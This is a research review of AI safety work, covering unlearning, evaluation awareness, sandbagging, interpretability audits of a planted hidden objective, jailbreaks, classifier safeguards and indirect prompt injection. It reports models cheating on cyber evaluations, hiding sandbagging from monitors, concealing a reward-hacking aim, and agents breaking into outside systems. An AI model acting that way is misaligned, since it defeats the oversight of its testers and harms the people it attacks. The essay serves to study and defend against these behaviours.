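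Extrapolation has had mixed success. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In 2026 it found that this length was doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The results also depend on how much computing power an agent may use during a test. When AISI raised that limit, both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress changed. A trend in task length also does little to predict abilities that appear without warning, the case that worried Hendrycks and colleagues most. Shevlane and colleagues listed this as a limit of forecasting from smaller models, because some capabilities emerge only at greater scale.

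### Making a model forget

Research on removing a capability after training is called unlearning. Its best-known benchmark for dangerous knowledge is *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Li, Pan and colleagues including Hendrycks. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but the team left out the most sensitive material so that attackers could not use the benchmark as a manual.

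The team also proposed a method of unlearning. It continues training the model so as to minimise a sum of two terms:

‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here *h* is the model's internal activity at one layer, and *h₀* is the original model's activity at that layer on the same text. The first term pushes the activity on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction *u*, scaled by *c*, which disrupts the information that later layers need. The second term keeps the activity on ordinary text close to the original, and α sets the balance between the two terms. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64 to 31 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one percentage point.

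Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that a capability might look absent when training had only hidden or partly removed it. Later experiments supported this. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the ability that unlearning had appeared to remove by training the model a little further on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retaught models some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on other forgotten facts that could not be deduced from the retaught ones. The models regained 88 per cent of their earlier accuracy, so most of the untaught facts must still have been in the weights.

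An alternative is to keep the material out of the training data. AISI studied this for protein models whose weights anyone can download. In October 2026 it reported that filtering was effective and selective, but that its effects might not survive further training by someone trying to restore the capability.

The big developers, meanwhile, have turned to access control. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cyber security, and Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos for users it has vetted. The hazardous knowledge stays in the model, where a vaccine researcher can use it. Access control now serves much of the purpose of unlearning, at least for models that stay on a company's own computers. It doesn't protect models that people can download, because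 they can run them without the safeguards. A reliable way to remove hazardous knowledge would still be useful for those models.

### What a low score can prove

The standard objection to capability tests is that they can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, because evaluators may have failed to bring it out. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, which had been around for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to reason in steps. OpenAI accepts the point and calls its results a lower bound on what a model can do.

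One response is to require stricter safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company applied them to Claude Opus 4 before release because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody acquire weapons to the degree its policy guarded against. Under such a rule, the developer has to argue that a model lacks the capability, and failing to find it is only part of the argument. AISI has published a template for these "inability" arguments about cyberattacks. Developers can also compare one model with another. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test, which is persuasive if the evaluators assessed Mythos 5 correctly.

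These replies are least convincing at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to compare with. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and found that this conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which people looked for strategic judgement and expert-level ideas in the model's answers and found them lacking. Outsiders would struggle to repeat those exercises. Anthropic has partly conceded the objection in its policy. The version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of an earlier system card.

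High scores also need checking, because a model can get the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test, which shows some skill but perhaps not the skill the evaluators meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned a simulation in which simple digital organisms evolved to detect when an experimenter was monitoring them and "played dead" until the monitoring was over. A language model that can tell a test from real use could likewise behave well, or badly, only during the test.

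Models now often mention in their reasoning that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. According to figures OpenAI published, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent of samples at the high setting. Given Astra's rates and the short time available for testing, Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

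More realistic tests reduce models' awareness of being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' coding work and had Astra take the final turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. The rate in the original work, which several models had done, was 0.76 per cent. After OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still drew about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, much the same difference as before. This is reassuring only to the extent that the models' written reasoning reveals their awareness, and other tests found that Astra had become much better at controlling that reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tried to avoid relying on written reasoning by inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)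 still lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

All of these figures come from tests of how models tend to behave. Capability tests can fail in a different way, because a model that recognises the test may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI used 400 questions from the WMDP benchmark to measure whether Astra could sandbag without being detected. When Astra was told to underperform, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent, and Sol's also fell. A monitoring model then checked both models' reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also saw the answers, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded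 that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to hide its sandbagging.

Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but not whether one would do so unprompted. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but that is reassuring only if the monitoring is good. The 2021 idea of planting flaws has become valuable for testing detection methods, because researchers who know where the flaws are can see which ones a method misses. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team, which did not know which models those were, could not reliably pick them out. Other auditors have used interpretability tools to search for planted objectives.

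### Why there are so few papers

Part of the explanation is that people who run these tests often have reasons not to publish. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a good elicitation technique is useful to an attacker, that other people can train a model on a test set for dangerous skills, and that results can reveal that a new kind of attack is possible. Questions posted online may also end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI has therefore kept its tacit-knowledge questions private. AISI said in December 2025 that until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

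The most informative tests also need an unreleased model, preferably one that doesn't refuse requests, and the developer decides who gets access and for how long. Apollo Research, for example, had access to Astra for three days. An academic who waits for the public release gets a model with safeguards, and the test may be too easy for newer models by the time a conference has reviewed the paper. The tests also tend to produce a judgement about one product, which suits a system card better than a conference looking for new methods.

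The tests have also become dangerous to run. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. In 2026 OpenAI agents working on a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since tightened the security of its test environment. A university group would first need comparable isolation and monitoring to run the same evaluations.

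## Why did interpretability become the largest area after being rated hard to advance?

A model that recognises it is being tested can mislead its testers. Interpretability researchers look inside the model, so they don't have to trust its behaviour. In 2022, interpretability looked like a poor choice for an additional researcher. Hendrycks and Mazeika rated its tractability one dot out of three, and Woodside and Hendrycks explained that the area had never found a solid approach.

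DARPA, the American military's research agency, had put tens of millions of dollars into interpretability without solid results. Woodside and Hendrycks dismissed nearly all work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The area also lacked metrics and had missed its own goals. One goal Woodside and Hendrycks named was using transparency tools to find special functionality that another person had planted in a model.

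They also listed objections in principle, without endorsing all of them. One is that knowing the parts of a complex system often does little to help predict how the whole behaves, much as knowing the body's mechanisms is a limited guide to whether a new drug will work. Another is that someone could label each of a model's millions of neurons and still not understand the model. A third is that researchers who want to catch backdoors or deception could work on those problems directly, with benchmarks to measure their progress.

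Critch and Krueger had been more favourable in 2020, when they put transparency first among their research directions. They compared an AI system to a company that must keep records for tax authorities, which makes illegal spending harder. Similar records of a system's internal processing might reveal a dangerous pattern before it led to harm. They thought developers should understand a powerful system well enough to judge its safety before deploying it, since it might later act too fast for people to oversee.

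Critch and Krueger added two warnings. Training a system to give explanations that people find convincing in effect trains it to deceive them whenever it has made a mistake. Better tools might also help engineers build more complex systems, and the tools might then fail on the most dangerous ones. None of this contradicts the low 2022 rating. Critch and Krueger explained why success would be valuable, and Hendrycks and Mazeika agreed but doubted that it would come soon.

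### Features and sparse autoencoders

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation, where each number is the activity of one neuron. Researchers want to know which features an activation contains. A feature is something the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this code has a bug". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than standing for one feature.

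In 2022 researchers at Anthropic studied an explanation called superposition. A model can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

From 2023 researchers tried to recover these directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation *h*, assigns a strength *f*ᵢ of zero or more to each of a large number of candidate features, and rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ in those proportions. Leaving out some constants, training minimises

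‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total feature strength and so favours explanations that use few features. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Every direction has length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by pairing long directions with tiny strengths.

Take a layer with only two neurons and three features, whose directions are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Let the activation be (1.9, 2.4) and λ be 0.2. Here are three ways to explain the activation:

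| Strengths of A, B, C | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 2.4, 0 | (1.9, 2.4) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.1, 0, 3 | (1.9, 2.4) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0, 0, 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The last explanation has the lowest total, although it is the only one with an error. It attributes the activity of both neurons to feature C and treats the remaining 0.1 as noise. In practice, the autoencoder also has to learn the directions from a very large number of activations. A person or another model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature.

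In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use. One was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held that feature at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature influenced what the model wrote, which researchers could not have learned just by labeling the feature according to the text that activated it.

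Sparse autoencoders gave the field an approach to pursue and metrics to improve, which addressed two of the complaints from 2022. But an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately using useless features.

### Circuits and plain sentences

A list of active features does not explain how a model gets from one to the next. In 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method in which researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features. They then estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on a single prompt, and draw the result as a network called an attribution graph. When Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, so the model had identified a possible rhyme in advance. But the method often fails, and Anthropic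 reported that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried.

Feature lists and graphs also take skill to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first receives an activation and writes a short text about it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the second succeeds, so the text should come to contain whatever matters most about the activation.

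This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The team therefore began by training both copies on summaries of the passages that had produced the activations. In some early runs without this step, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. After training on the summaries, the second copy accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent. The team also paraphrased the texts or translated them into French to check that the two copies had not developed a private code, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

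The texts still contain many false statements, and further training did not make them more accurate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring words. The team could check these statements only because they concerned the input. Nobody can check claims about what a model "believed" in the same way, so Critch and Krueger's worry about explanations that sound right but do not match the underlying process applies here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the texts to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means.

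They did this before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian long before it wrote any Russian. The team suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but not the answers. They searched the data and found such examples.

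They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations suggested it did in more than 5 per cent of the transcripts, slightly above the 4 per cent they found in ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. When the team made the prompts more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed about the same. But on a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the method found less awareness than the model's written reasoning showed, apparently because the team had sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long response. The figures are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how often a model suspects it is being tested.

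### Finding a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran something close to the test that Woodside and Hendrycks said the field had failed. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how one group trained a model with a secret aim and four other teams tried to discover it.

The secret aim was to please the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during preference training, even where its scores were mistaken. To give the model this aim, the first group trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The group then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. The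 model also exploited the other five, which the group had left out of this second stage as a check, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

The four teams did not know the aim or how the group had trained the model. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the aim, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the aim.

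This was a success for auditing, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability. The fourth team lacked both the training data and the weights, so its failure does not show which mattered. A later experiment by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which used AI agents as the auditors, suggested that the data mattered a great deal. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the autoencoder had served as an elaborate search engine for the incriminating documents. This matters because a real hidden aim might arise without any document that describes it.

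They then repeated the audit in a way that separated the two explanations. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text unrelated to the planted aim, and gave agents different combinations of these tools and the training data. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models, not just list its odd habits.

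| What the agents could search | Effect of natural language autoencoders | Effect of sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Agents found the aim in some runs | No reliable improvement |
| Data from the first stage only | None, since searching alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Agents found the aim more often | No reliable improvement |

In a typical successful run without access to training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read explanations of the model's activations that described it as a known bias of reward models. Agents that could search only the first stage's data often found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the data did worse because they expected the problem to be in the later training and searched mainly there.

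Interpretability has now met the goal of 2022 in at least one case without using the training data, though the conditions were favourable. The team built its tool from the altered model, whose weights already contained what it had learned from the documents. They also knew from earlier work which layer to examine, and the output of a tool trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. They had changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but helps their method. A planted aim may also be unusually easy to describe in English when the documents have already spelled it out in English. Other planted flaws can be harder to find, as AISI's auditing game on sandbagging showed.

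### Doubts, and two changes of course

Hendrycks did not change his mind as the field grew. In their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, he and Laura Hiscott criticised attempts to explain models by working upwards from small components. They argued that years of effort had produced little of practical value, and that nobody should expect to compress an enormous network into an explanation a person could grasp. They preferred to start with patterns spread across many neurons and study what those patterns do, as a psychologist can study a mind without tracing every cell.

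Google DeepMind's interpretability team supplied some of the best evidence for the doubters. In March 2025 it published a comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply each number in an activation by a learned weight and add up the results. The team tested how well each method detected harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. The ordinary probes did nearly perfectly, but probes limited to a few of the autoencoder's features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

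This is strong evidence against using the features to detect something that researchers already know how to describe. It is less relevant to an audit, because training a probe requires labelled examples of the target, and an auditor looking for an unknown problem has none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point about the Russian replies, saying it is hard to imagine which question anyone would have thought to ask. In their own audit, however, sparse autoencoders did not help with an unknown aim either.

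In December 2025 the DeepMind team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, with experiments to measure its progress. The paper's motivating example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's safety tests had unexpectedly found no misbehaviour. This did not mean that Anthropic had solved the problem, because the model often recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, as they later did for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often. The technique was simple and did not require a complete account of the model's circuits.

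Some readers of the post objected that important discoveries seldom begin with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what would follow from theirs. If so, a field that demands practical results within months may give up the research most likely to produce a breakthrough. That is possible, but supporters of any unproductive programme could make the same argument, and it does little to help a safety team decide when to stop.

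A year later Anthropic described a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

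The doubters were therefore largely right about the most ambitious version of the agenda item, at least so far. Hendrycks and Mazeika had hoped that people would one day predict a model's behaviour in various situations without testing it. Neither company's team now has a complete account of a model as its main aim, a change Lindsey attributed to present needs. But both teams kept working on interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than its predecessor's. As models write down less of what leads them to an answer, inspecting activations becomes more valuable. The simplest methods have become the most established in daily use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), for example, lists probes as the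 first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

### Why researchers kept choosing it

Use by developers cannot explain how the growth began, because interpretability overtook adversarial robustness at the main machine-learning conferences in 2023, two years before the audit of Sonnet 4.5. Sparse autoencoders for language models appeared only in 2023, so they explain the later growth better than the initial rise.

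Ease of entry probably mattered more. A student can download a small open model, train a sparse autoencoder on it with modest computing power and publish everything. Researchers who evaluate dangerous capabilities seldom have that freedom. Many interpretability tools are also free. In the Neuronpedia blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin announced a collaboration with Anthropic that lets visitors to the site try the method on open models. The site also offers circuit tracing and tests for sparse autoencoders, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code.

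Mentoring programmes give newcomers short projects based on such tools. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported on one from its fellowship, in which Kola Ayonrinde led an effort to improve the Jacobian lens, a method for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. The original lens averages measurements, some of them very noisy, from many positions in a text. The new version sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. Ayonrinde's team released the code, the finished lenses and an online demonstration so that other newcomers could build on them. Other fellows were still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026, more than a year after DeepMind had moved on to other work.

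As a result, the interpretability community is much wider than the few people who wrote the overview papers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT, several smaller organisations and the mentoring programme MATS.

Curiosity drew people to interpretability who might not have been persuaded by arguments about extinction. How a network plans a rhyme, for example, is interesting whether or not the answer improves safety. Hendrycks's strategy of using interesting problems to recruit academics worked very well for an area he considered crowded and unpromising. Newcomers could easily find something new to publish, which the tractability rating did not measure, even while the field's largest goals stayed out of reach.

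Interpretability also had powerful supporters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued that many of the risks of AI follow from the opacity of models. Opacity makes harmful behaviour hard to predict or rule out. It also makes definitive evidence of the danger hard to find, which weakens the case for acting. Anthropic gave the field a large team with access to frontier models, and it uses the results in its audits. When a model does something alarming, such as attacking real people's systems during a test, the company now has to explain publicly what led to it. Lindsey reports that the interpretability team has recently put significant effort into those investigations.

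## How did adversarial robustness move from images to language models?

When interpretability overtook adversarial robustness at the main conferences in 2023, robustness researchers were shifting to language models. Much of their earlier work had used image classifiers, where they could define an attack exactly. Robustness was a more urgent problem in language models, but most of the exact definitions no longer applied.

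### Small changes to an image

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model make a mistake. In the standard version, the attacker changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but the classifier gives it a different label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, noted that such changes could often reduce a classifier from better-than-human accuracy to random guessing.

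A very simple classifier shows how small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which here run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may move each value by at most 8/255, a limit that Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, give as typical of the early research. If the attacker moves every value in the harmful direction, the score falls by

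(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.02. Deep networks are more complicated, and researchers still do not fully understand why they are so vulnerable.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images:

min over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

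Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model is wrong. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Training seeks the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. In practice, the program repeatedly calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, uses this to find a damaging change, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image.

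Adversarial training helped, but Woodside and Hendrycks wrote in 2022 that it dramatically lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Even on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, no model was as robust as a person.

### What the overview papers wanted instead

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues thought that the field concentrated too much on small, bounded changes to inputs. Someone writing malware, for example, has no reason to make it look almost identical to a harmless program, as long as it gets past the detector. They asked for research on attacks that people can see and on attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. They also wanted more work on attackers who can only submit inputs and read outputs, and on defences that adapt while in use.

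Woodside and Hendrycks also considered an AI system that exploits errors in a learned measure of human values. They wanted such measures to be robust enough to maximise safely.

They nevertheless recommended vision as the better place to study the problem. They argued that attacks on text models were weaker and often could not use gradients, which an attacker can use to work out how to change each pixel in an image. Because attacks would get stronger as AI improved, they said, researchers should practise against the strongest available.

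### Attacks written in ordinary language

From 2023 many researchers turned to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse. Rando and colleagues explain why jailbreaks are a harder subject, and their argument can be put in terms of the formula for adversarial training. An attacker who can write anything has no original input x to stay close to, so there is no natural limit ε. There is also no single correct answer y. And "harmful" has no formal definition, so nobody can write down the loss L that the attacker is supposed to maximise.

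Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. Attackers can also cause a judge to misclassify answers, and a defence that works much like the judge may get a higher score than it deserves.

Shared benchmarks made results easier to compare. HarmBench, which Mazeika and others published in 2024, provides a fixed set of harmful requests and a common way of judging the replies. JailbreakBench followed the same year. Both mostly test single requests to a chatbot, and fixed collections of attacks quickly become outdated. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers who adapt can easily get past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

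The advice to study vision has held up badly, although its premise, that algorithms are poor at attacking text, remained true. Rando and colleagues describe the algorithms' search as close to random and its results as mostly gibberish. But people were better attackers than the algorithms, using role play, persuasion and long conversations. These methods have no counterpart in attacks on images, so a defence against tiny changes to an image offers little protection against them. Woodside and Hendrycks had themselves listed the objection that little knowledge seemed to pass between research on images and research on text.

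Robustness researchers brought one useful habit to language models, that of testing a defence against attackers who know how it works. Adversarial robustness for images is still unsolved, and some researchers continue to work on it.

### Classifiers around the model

A developer can guard a language model with other models instead of trying to make the model itself impossible to fool. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that protect a Claude model against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

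The team starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and the team adds translations, paraphrases and known styles of attack, then trains the classifiers on the results. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate new examples.

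To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the great majority of questions in a subject. They told participants how the system was designed and offered up to $15,000 per report. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had submitted a strategy that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

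The team then built a more permissive version and tested it with automated attacks concerning chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the model alone and less than 5 per cent of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. These are good results, but the thousands of hours of human attacks tested the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

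*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports human attacks on systems that a company could use in practice. Testers found several universal jailbreaks for the 2025 design, taking an average of 27 hours each. That design checked the answer without the prompt, so the team switched to a classifier that evaluates both together. The new classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

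A linear probe was added to reduce the compute needed for screening. It reads activations that Claude already computes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a larger classifier. The final score for those cases weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

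| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer (2025 design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

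A serious weakness here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The reduction in computing is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and if attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12 per cent. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

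The 2025 contest also happened to test the worry about learned measures of value. A language model graded the answers, and participants earned money according to its grades. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mostly exploited the grader, for instance with very long answers that scored well without being very useful. These participants had found errors in the measure, much as Woodside and Hendrycks feared an AI system would.

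### The price of wider safeguards

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is achievable for a narrow set of weapons questions. Broader safeguards have affected users much more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that some Fable 5 queries would go to a weaker model, which happened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. The rate depends heavily on the subject. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, one outside evaluator found that the weaker model took over on about 8 per cent of a set of economically useful tasks, and another reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the evaluator's biology and cyber security questions.

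Anthropic has since added a classifier that stopped over 99 per cent of attempts with the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. These changes are a slow version of the adaptive defence that Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for, in that staff retrain the classifier between attacks.

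Developers accept these drawbacks because the safeguards let them sell the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its safeguards. Robustness to attack was mainly a research topic in 2021, but it has since become a condition for releasing some of the most capable models, which is a large part of why the item took root.

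### Agents that read hostile text

In an indirect prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and an AI agent follows them when it reads the text during a task. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas a jailbreak usually comes from the user. If the agent can send money or delete files, the attack is much more serious than a chatbot's rude answer.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest to measure the danger, with support from AISI and several AI companies. They built 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed in most of them, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user in its final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent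 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

The number of successes rose steadily with the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Unlike most real attackers, they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But each attack had only one turn, so they could not respond to what the agent did.

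Newer models resist attacks better. On a test from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. But OpenAI has said that the problem may never be fully solved.

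Attack success rates depend greatly on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, 200 attempts would almost always be enough, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others, and a single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to either kind.

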